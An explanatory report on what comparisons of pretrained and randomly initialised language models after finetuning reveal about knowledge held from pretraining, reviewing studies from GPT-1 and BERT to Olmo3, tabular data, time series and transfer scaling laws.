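# Pretrained versus random starting weights in finetuning, and what the difference shows about the knowledge language models already hold

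## The comparison and the claim drawn from it

Researchers can train a neural network for a particular task starting either from weights produced by earlier training on other material or from random weights. The pretrained network usually scores better after training on the task, often by a wide margin, and many researchers take that margin as a sign of how much the model already knew. On this view, a few thousand examples of the task mostly bring out an ability the model had before finetuning.

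### Weights, pretraining and finetuning

A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the results through a fixed non-linear step to the next layer. The architecture is the number, width and wiring of the layers. The weights determine what a network with that architecture computes, and a large language model has billions of them. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network examples, measures the error of its output with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

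Training adjusts a network's weights, so the weights need starting values. Random initialisation draws these values from a probability distribution, scaled so that signals neither vanish nor grow too large as they pass through the layers. The network then has its full architecture but has not yet learned anything. Training this network directly on the task data is called training from a random start, or training from scratch.

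Pretraining comes between setting a model's random starting weights and finetuning it. During pretraining, a language model reads a very large general corpus and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word (some older models, such as Google's BERT, learn to fill in blanked-out words instead). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces what is called a base model. Finetuning continues training the base model on a much smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour. Post-training is the wider term for everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

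Researchers score the trained network on held-out test data, which comes from the same source as the training examples but is not used in training. A network with millions of weights can memorise a thousand answers, so its score on the training examples shows little about how it will handle new ones.

### One architecture, two starts

Suppose the staff of a shop that sells coffee grinders have marked 1,500 customer reviews as positive or negative, and the shop wants a classifier to mark future reviews. It uses 1,000 of the reviews for training and 500 for testing. It takes two copies of one language model architecture, one with pretrained weights and the other with random weights, and gives each a small new output layer that returns one of the two labels. It then trains both copies on the same 1,000 reviews. If the pretrained copy marks 93% of the test reviews correctly and the other marks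 74% correctly (invented figures), the gap is 19 points.

In symbols, let $\theta$ be the starting weights, $D$ the task data, $A$ the training procedure (the rule for adjusting weights, the size of the steps, the moment to stop) and $S$ the score on the test set. Then

$$\text{gap} = S(A(\theta_{\text{pretrained}}, D)) - S(A(\theta_{\text{random}}, D)).$$

The design is appealing because so little differs between the two models being compared. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, give this as their reason for replacing the weights of BERT layers with random ones instead of removing or freezing the layers. Replacement changes only the starting values of the weights and keeps the architecture and its capacity the same.

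Training both copies for the same number of steps may not be a fair comparison, because a random start often learns more slowly and may be stopped too early. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), which compares the two starts on images of cells, keeps the data splits, optimiser and evaluation constant but gives the randomly initialised networks a longer training schedule. The training is therefore not strictly equal, but the test is arguably fairer.

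### The inference, step by step

The argument from the gap to the model's knowledge has three steps:

1. The two runs differ only in their starting weights, so the gap comes from something that pretraining put into those weights.
2. That something is knowledge relevant to the task.
3. Finetuning therefore mainly teaches the model to use knowledge it already holds.

The design supports step 1 about as well as any machine learning experiment supports a causal claim, provided the researchers repeat the random start with several draws, so that one unlucky draw cannot produce the gap. But the gap depends on the dataset $D$ and the procedure $A$, which appear in both terms of the formula, as well as on the two starting points. If the shop had 100,000 training reviews, the same pretrained weights might give a much smaller gap, so the 19 points don't measure an amount stored in the weights.

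Step 2 names the cause of the gap, but the comparison cannot identify the cause because it swaps all the weights at once. Pretrained weights differ from random ones in many ways. They encode associations between words and routines for handling syntax, and they also have different numerical traits, such as the typical size of the weights in each layer. Any of these differences could produce a gap.

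Step 3 would not follow even if step 2 were true. Both copies receive the same finetuning, so comparing them cannot show how much finetuning contributed. For example, coffee enthusiasts use "retention" for the grounds that stay behind in the machine, so "almost no retention" is high praise. Suppose the pretrained weights hold no trace of this usage. The pretrained copy may still learn it from a dozen training reviews, because it can already use the surrounding sentences as context. The random copy cannot, so it does not learn the usage. The gap between the copies then grows because of something the pretrained copy learned during finetuning, even though prior knowledge made it easier to learn.

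### Four explanations of the gap

Step 2 assumes that the pretrained model's lead comes from stored knowledge of the task's subject. The pretraining corpus probably contained grinder reviews and forum threads about coffee, from which the model may have learned that "clumping" and "static" are complaints. If this knowledge explains the lead, a model pretrained on text without coffee or product reviews should lose most of that lead.

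The pretrained model's lead could also come from general skill with language or computation. To label "the old one was awful, this one isn't" correctly, a classifier has to handle negation and work out which machine each clause is about, but it doesn't need to know anything about grinders. Some of the skill may not even be linguistic, since copying, comparing and keeping track of order are useful for almost any sequence of symbols. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes the semantic content that models absorb from their abilities for manipulating it. It proposes training the abilities first, on sequences that simple algorithms generate and that contain no facts about the world. If this explanation is right, a model could keep its lead after pretraining on text that never mentions coffee, and perhaps after pretraining on no natural language at all.

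Pretrained weights may also be easier to optimise. Training adjusts the weights in steps to reduce error, and the error changes more smoothly around some starting points than others. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) uses the term "optimization advantage" for faster convergence from pretrained weights than from random ones. Weights could have this advantage without containing any knowledge. *Target noise* (2026) presents an extreme case, a method that pretrains a network to fit pure random noise before the real training begins. An advantage in speed alone affects the final score only if training stops before the slower copy catches up, or if the slower copy gets stuck, so the length of the schedule matters.

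Studies of BERT have framed the possible explanations for the benefit of pretraining in different ways. *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021) examines whether a pretrained model succeeds because it generalises better to unseen examples or because its training loss falls more easily. Tamkin and colleagues contrast layers that form a learned sequence of processing steps, each depending on the output of earlier layers, with layers that are individually well initialised. If the layers were only well initialised, their order should not matter, which can be tested by shuffling them before finetuning.

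The remaining explanation is that 1,000 reviews may be far too few for the copy that starts from random weights. Each positive-or-negative label carries at most one bit, so the labels carry at most 1,000 bits in total, or 125 bytes. From these, the random copy has to learn both how English expresses approval and what this shop's customers dislike. The word "underwhelming" may appear only once in the training reviews, and a word that appears only in the test reviews keeps its random starting values.

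A shortage of reviews cannot create a gap alone, since the pretrained copy is finetuned on the same 1,000 reviews. The shortage makes whatever pretraining supplied more useful, but it also calls into question the idea that pretraining supplied something the task data could not. If the gap closes as the shop collects more reviews, a model with random starting weights can reach the same score by learning from the task itself, and the original 19-point gap reflected how pretraining reduced the number of reviews needed.

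All four can be true at once, in proportions that vary from task to task.

### Three senses of "knowledge"

Much of the disagreement over step 2 is probably about what "knowledge" means. In the narrowest sense, it means facts, such as that a certain firm makes a certain grinder, or that "retention" refers to leftover grounds. Arbitrary facts are useful in experiments because a model can't derive them by reasoning and can only learn them from data. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses the identifiers that a medical vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology, assigns to its terms. Even facts like these can be partly known, since a model may give the right identifier a slightly raised probability and still never output it. The paper suggests, while warning that the idea is somewhat speculative, that finetuning may then adjust an existing association instead of forming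 one from scratch.

Skills are procedures that work on inputs new to the model. A model that handles negation, for example, can do so in a review written after its training. Nobody could list a skill's content as a set of statements, and a test of facts would not measure it.

In the loosest sense, the knowledge a model already holds consists of features. A feature is a quantity that one layer computes from its input and a later layer can use, such as a number that is high whenever a passage expresses disappointment. If the base model already computes that number, the new output layer of the grinder classifier needs only one large weight on it. Yet a base model might compute the number and still not give a sensible answer when asked whether a review was negative.

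*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) treats a layer as general to the degree that its features transfer from one task to another. Tamkin and colleagues point out, however, that ordinary finetuning transfers the layer's weights, which define a way of processing inputs that may change a good deal during training. A layer can therefore help with a task even if its features had no visible connection to that task at the start. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) accordingly distinguishes reusing features from refining them.

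Step 2 is easiest to believe about features and hardest to establish about facts. Someone who says the grinder model "already knew what a bad review looks like" may be talking only about features, while a listener takes it as a claim about facts.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known general statement of step 3, which it calls the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities" come almost wholly from pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in conversation with users. A subdistribution of formats is roughly one manner of writing among the many in the pretraining corpus. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of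 examples should be enough for it. To test this, they finetuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses.

According to the corollary, if the hypothesis is true, a small dataset is enough. Inferring the hypothesis from a small dataset's success is riskier, because a small dataset might also be enough when a capable model learns new things quickly, as with "retention". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that success with a few examples shows that superficial methods can achieve alignment to a certain degree, but does not validate the hypothesis.

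Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. Some supporters stress how few examples a model needs, others how few weights have to change, and others that a well-designed prompt can be enough without any training. Without definitions, it is unclear whether these are evidence for one claim or for three. They make the claim measurable by restating it in terms of the length of the program needed to reach a given score with the model's help.

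Vergara-Browne and colleagues also state the hypothesis more broadly than Zhou and colleagues did, applying it to post-training in general rather than to formats for talking to users. In the grinder classifier, answering with one of two labels is clearly a format, but telling a disappointed customer from a satisfied one looks more like a capability. The original wording does not specify how much of that skill finetuning could teach before the hypothesis would be false.

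### Elicitation and teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, divide finetuning into elicitation, which brings out structure that was already in the model but not readily accessible, and teaching, which adds predictive structure that the model lacked. They consider the difference important for safety because people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with little data and computing power, while teaching an absent one requires more.

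Scoring the pretrained model before finetuning does not show whether it already holds the relevant knowledge. Two models may both mark half of the grinder reviews correctly, which is chance, even though one computes a good disappointment feature that is not yet connected to the labels and the other has no such feature. A rising score during finetuning does not separate them either, because both will improve with training.

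Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to explain why elicitation can need so little data. For example, a learner might have eight equally likely rules for handling a review, such as judging, summarising or translating it. Its uncertainty about which rule to use is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and a single example that fits only one of the eight removes all of it. The learner already has the rule for judging a review, so the example only has to show that this is the one to use.

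*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives an older definition based on dataset size. It counts a model as capable of a task if finetuning on much less data than pretraining used can make it perform the task. Nearly all finetuning meets that condition, including finetuning on the shop's 1,000 reviews, so the meaning of "retention" would count as latent even though it was absent from the pretraining data. The definition also refers to techniques that harness latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities", but that distinction is what needs to be tested.

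In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) look at what a model can produce before finetuning. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of texts, so the mere possibility of an output is too weak a test of what the model can already do. They instead use the model's accessible support, the behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more likely, while creation, which this report calls teaching, adds behaviours to it. If the shop asks a base model to explain what a reviewer disliked and 3 answers in 100 are right, finetuning that raises the figure to 95 is elicitation, however impressive the result looks on a first-try test. (The two-label task wouldn't work here, because a coin toss also gives the right label half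 the time.) If no right answer turned up in as many samples as the shop could draw, the same final score would point to creation. The distinction depends on the budget, so a laboratory that can draw a million samples may find that a model already has an ability the shop didn't find with a hundred.

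## Direct comparisons of pretrained and random starts

The grinder shop's 19-point gap was a made-up example, but researchers have measured real gaps since at least 2018. They usually do this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method, here pretraining, to see how much it mattered.

### GPT-1 and BERT

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenAI's GPT-1 and compared it with the same architecture trained without pretraining. GPT-1 was a 12-layer network pretrained on over 7,000 unpublished books and then finetuned on each of a range of language tasks, mostly for three epochs (passes through the training data). Its average score over eight tasks was 74.7, compared with 59.9 without pretraining. The paper reports the difference as a 14.8% decrease, but it is 14.8 points, or about a fifth of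 the pretrained model's score.

Another ablation kept the pretraining but replaced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The pretrained LSTM averaged 69.1, 9.2 points above the transformer without pretraining, so on these tasks pretraining mattered more than the choice of architecture.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) compared pretrained and random starts for BERT on seven of the same eight tasks. Their version of BERT has 12 layers, like GPT-1, and the same width. The table shows both sets of results, with the dataset sizes that Kovaleva and colleagues list.

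| Task | Examples | GPT-1, random | GPT-1, pretrained | BERT, random | BERT, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a sentence positive or negative? | 70,000 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 80.5 | 92 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? (F1) | 5,800 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 8,600 | 30.9 | 82.0 | 2.9 | 82.7 |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? (F1) | 400,000 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 0 | 65.2 |
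| MNLI: does one sentence imply another? | 440,000 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 61.0 | 78.6 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 130,000 | 71.2 | 88.1 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| RTE: does one sentence imply another? | 2,700 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 64.6 |

F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. The other rows give accuracy, except that Radford and colleagues report a correlation for STS-B.

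The pretrained start scores higher in every row, but the gaps don't all mean the same thing. A gap can be small because both models do poorly, as with GPT-1 on RTE, where even the pretrained model got just 56% on a task with two possible answers. The gap there is only 2.2 points, although RTE has the fewest examples and so might be expected to benefit most from pretraining.

By contrast, BERT's random start scored an F1 of 0 on QQP, meaning it correctly identified no duplicate questions after training on a dataset of 400,000 pairs. Its accuracy was still 63.2%, because most pairs aren't duplicates. On QNLI and RTE, it scored at about chance level.

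The model finetuned from random weights probably learned nothing on MRPC either, despite its F1 of 81.2. Kovaleva and colleagues report that BERT without any finetuning had an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 31.6% on MRPC, which is what a model gets by always answering "no" if 68.4% of the pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "yes" would then give an accuracy of 68.4% and an F1 of 81.2, and the random start had 68.3% and 81.2.

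The random-start BERT seems to have learned next to nothing on five of the seven tasks, including STS-B, where it scored 2.9. Yet a GPT-1 network of similar size, also without pretraining, reached 65.5 on QQP and 71.2 on QNLI, so a network can learn at least some of these tasks from random weights. The BERT runs probably stalled. Kovaleva and colleagues used the batch size and the three epochs that BERT's creators had recommended for finetuning, and those settings were not chosen for random weights. Much of the 35-point gap on QNLI may therefore reflect how hard the random network was to train with these settings, which is the optimisation explanation from the previous section.

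Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that pretrained BERT contains linguistic knowledge that helps with the tasks. They point out that BERT without finetuning even beat the finetuned random start on STS-B and QNLI. But the QNLI scores, 52.8% and 49.5%, are both at chance level. SST-2 and MNLI support the conclusion better, because the random start clearly learned something on those tasks and still scored 11.5 and 17.6 points lower than the pretrained start.

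The same table shows that finetuning raised pretrained BERT's scores by 35.9 points on average. On SST-2, pretrained BERT scored 49.1% without finetuning and reached 92% with it, while the random start scored 80.5% after finetuning. As with the grinder classifier, the 49.1% doesn't show that pretrained BERT lacked knowledge of sentiment, because its new output layer hadn't been trained on any labels.

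Radford and colleagues tested for prior ability more directly by devising ways to make the model do tasks before any finetuning. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of each sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores on these makeshift tests rose steadily as pretraining went on. Since the model had not been trained on labelled examples, any above-chance accuracy must have come from pretraining.

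### T5 and the gap that closed

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper behind the T5 model, gave its random start a much better chance. The network has about 220 million weights and treats every task as turning one text into another. The pretrained version first trained on about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text. Both versions then trained on the tasks for 262,144 steps of roughly 65,000 tokens, or about 17 billion tokens. That is half as many as in pretraining, though on small datasets most of them are repeats. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and reported the one with the best validation score, so training for too long wouldn't have lowered either version's reported score.

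| Task | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE (the collection that contains the tasks above) | 66.22 | 83.28 |
| SuperGLUE (a later collection of language tasks) | 53.04 | 71.36 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 50.31 | 80.88 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summarising news) | 17.60 | 19.24 |
| English to Romanian | 24.04 | 27.65 |
| English to German | 25.86 | 26.98 |
| English to French | 39.77 | 39.82 |

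Even with the long schedule, the random start trailed by 17 to 31 points on the first three rows. If it had only been learning more slowly, it would have had time to catch up, so the schedule is a less likely explanation for these gaps than for BERT's.

On English to French translation, the pretrained and random starts differ by 0.05 BLEU (a measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation). Ten runs of the pretrained version had a standard deviation of 0.09, so the two starts perform about equally well. The researchers explain that the French dataset is large enough to make the gains from pretraining marginal. They included the task to see what happens when data is plentiful, and they describe Romanian, where the gap is 3.6 points, as a lower-resource benchmark.

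The amount of task data looks like a better explanation for the French result than the fact that the model was pretrained only on English text. That text included no Romanian either, and pretraining still helped with Romanian. However, three language pairs that also differ in other ways can't settle the question.

The pretrained model had surely learned a lot of English before finetuning, which is useful for translating into French because a translator has to understand the English sentence. But the model with random starting weights could learn the same English from the translation pairs. The two can therefore tie even when the pretrained model starts with useful knowledge.

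### Olmo 3 on mathematics and instructions

These early networks are tiny by current standards. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared random and pretrained weights in two recent open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo3. Starting Olmo3 from pretrained rather than random weights raised its best score from 1.1% to 67.6% on GSM8K and from 26.6% to 68.5% on IFEval.

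GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The model's written answer counts as correct if the final result is right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on MetaMath, which extends the GSM8K training set to 395,000 examples.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. For example, a prompt might ask for an explanation of a concept in all lowercase or without commas. IFEval has no training data, so the researchers took about 15,000 similar prompts from another project and had a larger model, Olmo3 32B Thinking, write ten answers to each. After discarding wrong and duplicate answers, they had 37,000 examples.

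The "best score" is the highest score reached by any of several adaptation methods. The researchers measured task complexity by program length, so they needed programs of many different lengths. Some programs gave the model a prompt with a few worked examples and changed no weights. Others trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original model fixed. The rest trained the model itself, using as few as eight examples or as many as the full dataset. Prompts and adapters rely on a model that already does something sensible, so training all the weights probably produced the random start's best scores.

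The 67.6% required both pretraining and adaptation, as BERT's high score on sentiment did. Before any adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo3, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. These weak scores are more informative than BERT's score before adaptation, because a language model can write an answer without a new output layer. They may still understate the models' arithmetic ability if the models often failed to give the answer in the expected format.

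The random start's 26.6% on IFEval probably doesn't show much ability to follow instructions. This is an inference from how the test works, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't discuss it. Some of the rules are easy to satisfy by accident. Gibberish without commas obeys "do not use commas", because the program that checks the rule doesn't check whether the response answers the rest of the prompt. Training could also teach the random network a few surface habits, such as writing in lowercase, without teaching it to read the instruction. Accidental success is much rarer on GSM8K, where a random number is almost never the right answer, and the random start scores 1.1%.

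The raw gaps between the pretrained and random starts, 41.9 points on IFEval and 66.5 on GSM8K, are hard to compare because the random starts scored differently on the two benchmarks. Pretraining closed 57% of the distance between the random start's score and a perfect score on IFEval, and 67% on GSM8K. These percentages are closer together than the raw gaps.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot SmolLM3's results from random starting weights but do not give the values. Starting from pretrained weights, the model peaked at 58.4% on GSM8K and 49.6% on IFEval. The researchers say pretraining makes strong performance accessible in both models.

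The random start's poor performance is unsurprising. To solve a word problem, the model had to learn English, arithmetic and the form of a solution from 395,000 examples, whereas Olmo3's pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens. The result shows that pretraining supplied something essential that the finetuning data could not replace, but not how much of it was arithmetic and how much was English.

### Tables and text

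The advantage of pretraining on text is less obvious when the data comes from a table. In *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, Fadlon and Bar (2026) compared pretrained and random starting weights on both text and tables. They used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B, with roughly a billion weights each.

Five of the datasets are tables, each with a yes-or-no answer to predict. They cover bank customers in a marketing campaign (36,168 training rows), personal incomes (39,074), housing in California (16,512), German credit applicants (800) and heart patients (734). Fadlon and Bar turned each row into text by listing its values with their names, so a patient's record begins "Age: 58, Sex: M" and ends with a question about heart disease. The other three datasets are for language tasks: predicting whether one sentence follows from another (549,367 pairs from SNLI),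 classifying sentiment (67,349 sentences from SST-2) and sorting questions by type (5,452 from TREC).

Fadlon and Bar trained models from both starts for up to ten epochs, with three random seeds for each start, and stopped early when the validation score no longer improved. They scored the text tasks by accuracy and the tables by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 50%.

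The pretrained and random starts performed nearly equally on the tables, and in several cases the random start matched or beat the pretrained one. A clear gap remained on the text tasks, even on SNLI, which has half a million examples. Fadlon and Bar conclude that most of the performance on tables comes from the architecture and the finetuning, and little from what the model learned about language.

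One of the five ties is probably very weak evidence about the effect of pretraining. The finetuned Llama model has a ROC-AUC of 100 on the California data, meaning it ranks over 4,000 test cases perfectly. Either the question is very easy in this form or the answer has leaked into the prompt, and in both cases almost any starting weights would work.

Fadlon and Bar also tested larger Llama models on the tables without finetuning. On heart disease, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 87.1 and the 8-billion model 75.6, so text pretraining evidently teaches a model something about which patients have the disease. The finetuned 1-billion model scored 93.1. If the small model had picked up a weaker version of the same knowledge, finetuning on 734 patients was enough to make that knowledge redundant. As with French, a tie between the pretrained and random starts is poor evidence that the pretrained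 weights held nothing relevant.

Fadlon and Bar tested how the gap depends on the amount of data by training pretrained and randomly initialized models on random subsets, drawing a new subset for each of the three seeds. With 32 rows of a table, both did badly. Between 128 and 512 rows, the pretrained models did modestly but consistently better, and their lead shrank considerably from about 1,024 rows on. On the text tasks, the pretrained models led by a wide margin at every subset size. That lead was much smaller with the full training sets but did not disappear. Text may therefore differ from tables mainly in needing far more data before pretraining becomes unnecessary.

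They then varied how many of the lower pretrained layers they kept, giving the layers above them random weights before finetuning. On text, performance improved gradually with each additional pretrained layer, though on TREC it levelled off early. On tables, the first pretrained layer gave nearly all the benefit, and models that kept only one or two often matched or slightly outperformed the full pretrained model.

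In a simpler test that supported the same conclusion, Fadlon and Bar trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from what each layer of the pretrained model computes, before any finetuning. The predictions improved from layer to layer on text but stayed about the same on tables. Finally, they cut the models down to a single pretrained layer connected directly to the output. On tables, this reduced model performed about as well as the full one.

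Fadlon and Bar take this to mean that nearly all the transferable information for tables is in the lowest layers. They may be right, but pretraining gave hardly any advantage with the full training sets, since a model with no pretrained layers did nearly as well. The one-layer model could have succeeded just because the tables are simple enough for one layer. A one-layer model with random weights would help decide between the two explanations, but they don't report one.

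### How random was the random start?

According to their method section, Fadlon and Bar randomised only the transformer layers of their random-start model and kept the pretrained embeddings, although they describe the model at one point as entirely re-initialised. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network, and pretraining gives tokens with related meanings similar lists. The random-start model therefore began with a usable representation of words like "married" and "technician". Fadlon and Bar also drew the random weights from a distribution with the same spread as the pretrained weights, so the randomised layers kept one of the numerical traits that pretraining produces.

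Because the random start had pretrained embeddings, the tie on the tables shows only that the pretrained transformer layers added little beyond those embeddings, not that pretraining as a whole added little. On text, the random start fell behind even with the pretrained embeddings, and a fully random start would presumably have fallen further behind.

Other details favour the pretrained start. Fadlon and Bar finetuned it in two ways, training either all the weights or a small adapter, and reported whichever did better. They used only the first method for the random start. Despite this advantage, the pretrained start did no better than the random start on tables, which makes that result a little stronger. The Llama model is also an "Instruct" version, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so its gap on text includes whatever that training contributed.

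*Making Pre-trained Language Models Great on Tabular Prediction* (2024) is a partial counterpoint. It compares three starting points for TP-BERTa, a model for tables: random weights, weights from the language model RoBERTa, and weights pretrained further on a large collection of tables. On datasets where the change was significant, pretraining on tables improved AUC by an average of 3.16% over random weights and 2.79% over RoBERTa's weights. The paper attributes RoBERTa's advantage over random weights to the semantic knowledge in language models. Judging by these averages, that advantage was small and most of the benefit came from pretraining on other tables, so pretraining on text seems to provide little of what tables require.

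### Time series

Forecasting models often take only numbers as input, such as hourly electricity use. Several research groups had built forecasters around pretrained language models, on the theory that a model good at sequences of words might be good at other sequences. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) tested popular methods of this kind by removing the language model or replacing it with a basic component. The simpler versions did as well or better and needed orders of magnitude less computing power. Randomising the language model's weights before training did not affect the forecasts.

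Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that such negative results come from small datasets, methods that use only the first few layers of the language model, and tests on the same kind of data as in training. They trained on 55 datasets at once, then tested on ten of these and on seven that the model had not seen. The collection has over 8 billion observations. They used the complete GPT-2 and also gave it a written description of each dataset, so that it could use its knowledge of language.

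In the main reported result, pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 test datasets, but the language model stayed frozen and only the small networks that feed it and read its output were trained. A frozen random network scrambles its input and can't learn to do otherwise. It did worse on all 17 datasets than using no language model at all. The result shows that GPT-2's weights are better than a fixed scrambler, which is much easier than beating a network trained from random weights.

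Qiu and colleagues also ran a version that trains the language model along with the rest, which makes it relevant to finetuning. Pretrained weights beat random ones on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven new ones. If the two were equally good, pretrained weights would win 12 or more of the 17 comparisons by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence favors pretraining but isn't strong. Qiu and colleagues say that pretraining matters most when the test data differs from the training data. In this version, pretrained weights won about as often on the familiar datasets (70%) as on the new ones (71%), although the size of the wins could still differ.

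When its weights could be trained, the random network also beat the version without a language model on seven of the ten familiar datasets and on all seven new ones. So some of the apparent benefit of language models in forecasting comes from having a large trainable network.

If the reply is right, forecasting doesn't fit the pattern from translation, where more task data makes pretraining less useful. Qiu and colleagues find that pretraining helps on a very large, mixed collection, while the earlier paper found no benefit on small, separate datasets. General skill with sequences may help more on a mixed collection than on a single series, or the written descriptions may have helped. Their experiments differed from the earlier work in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

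### What makes a comparison fair

These studies disagree partly because they treat the random start differently, most obviously in how long they train it. *XTab* (2023), which pretrains a network on many tables, handles this well by comparing both starts on two schedules. The light schedule lasts three epochs, while the heavy one has no fixed limit and stops once the validation score has not improved for three epochs. The pretrained start generally did better on both, so pretraining probably did more than speed up finetuning.

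The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, probably matters as much. Finetuning normally uses a low rate because large adjustments can destroy what pretrained weights encode. Random weights contain nothing learned that could be lost, and they need to change more. Radford and colleagues used a maximum learning rate of 0.00025 when they pretrained GPT-1 from random weights and 0.0000625, a quarter of that, for most of the finetuning. The T5 researchers began pretraining at 0.01 and finetuned at 0.001. If researchers also use the finetuning rate for a random start, they may be training it at a fraction of the rate they would otherwise choose for random weights.

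The fair procedure is to try a range of learning rates for each start separately and compare the best results. Fadlon and Bar used a single rate of 0.0002 for all their experiments. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried two rates per training method and never went above 0.0001 when training all the weights, so random weights might be able to score higher than 1.1% on GSM8K. It seems very unlikely that a better rate would recover much of a 66-point gap. A better rate might well change the result for BERT on QQP, where the random start learned nothing from 400,000 examples.

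Finetuning results also depend on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) finetuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four datasets, changing only the random seeds, and the results differed substantially. The order of the training examples and the random initial values of the newly added weights contributed about equally to the variation. On small datasets, many runs diverged partway through training. Even the pretrained start therefore needs several runs, and both starts need the same number, because the best of twenty runs will usually beat the best of three even if the starts are equally good.

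A model with random starting weights can still inherit a little information through its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build a tokeniser's vocabulary from a large body of text. The T5 researchers used web pages in English, German, French and Romanian, so a random start that keeps their tokeniser inherits some information about which strings of letters are common in those languages. This is usually harmless because the pretrained and random starts share the tokeniser, and giving them different ones would change the inputs as well as the weights.

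*Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* reports that randomising only BERT's word embeddings made the finetuned model perform worse than keeping all its pretrained weights. An experiment that measures what pretraining as a whole contributes therefore has to randomise the embeddings too. Fadlon and Bar kept them pretrained, which was reasonable because they wanted to isolate the layers that process words in context.

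## Experiments that vary the amount of finetuning data

The French translation result and the results on tables suggest that the gap between pretrained and random starts depends heavily on the amount of task data, so it makes sense to measure the gap by the amount of data needed instead of in percentage points. If the grinder shop kept collecting reviews, and the random copy needed 40,000 to reach the 93% that the pretrained copy reached with 1,000 (invented figures again), pretraining would have reduced the number of reviews needed by 39,000.

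### The gap in units of data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much extra Python data a model with random starting weights would need to match a pretrained model of the same size. They called this quantity effective data transferred. They trained transformers on up to 22 billion characters of Python from GitHub, with 3% held out for testing. Some models started from random weights, and others had first trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Model size and dataset size each spanned about four orders of magnitude, and each run stopped when the model did best.

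To get the effective data for one pretrained model, they noted its loss on the test code and found how much Python a random start of the same size needed to reach that loss. Subtracting the Python that the pretrained model had used leaves the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_T$ is the effective data transferred and $D_F$ is the size of the finetuning dataset, both in characters of Python. $N$ is the number of weights, excluding embeddings. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were fitted to the experiments. For transfer from text to Python, $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

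Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. Then

$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \times (3 \times 10^5)^{0.18} \times (4 \times 10^7)^{0.38} \approx 1.4 \times 10^8.$$

A model with random starting weights would need about 140 million more characters to do as well, so pretraining had the same effect as multiplying the dataset by about 475. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiplier of roughly 1,000 off their graph for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for an individual measurement. With 3 million characters of Python, the formula's multiplier falls to about 72.

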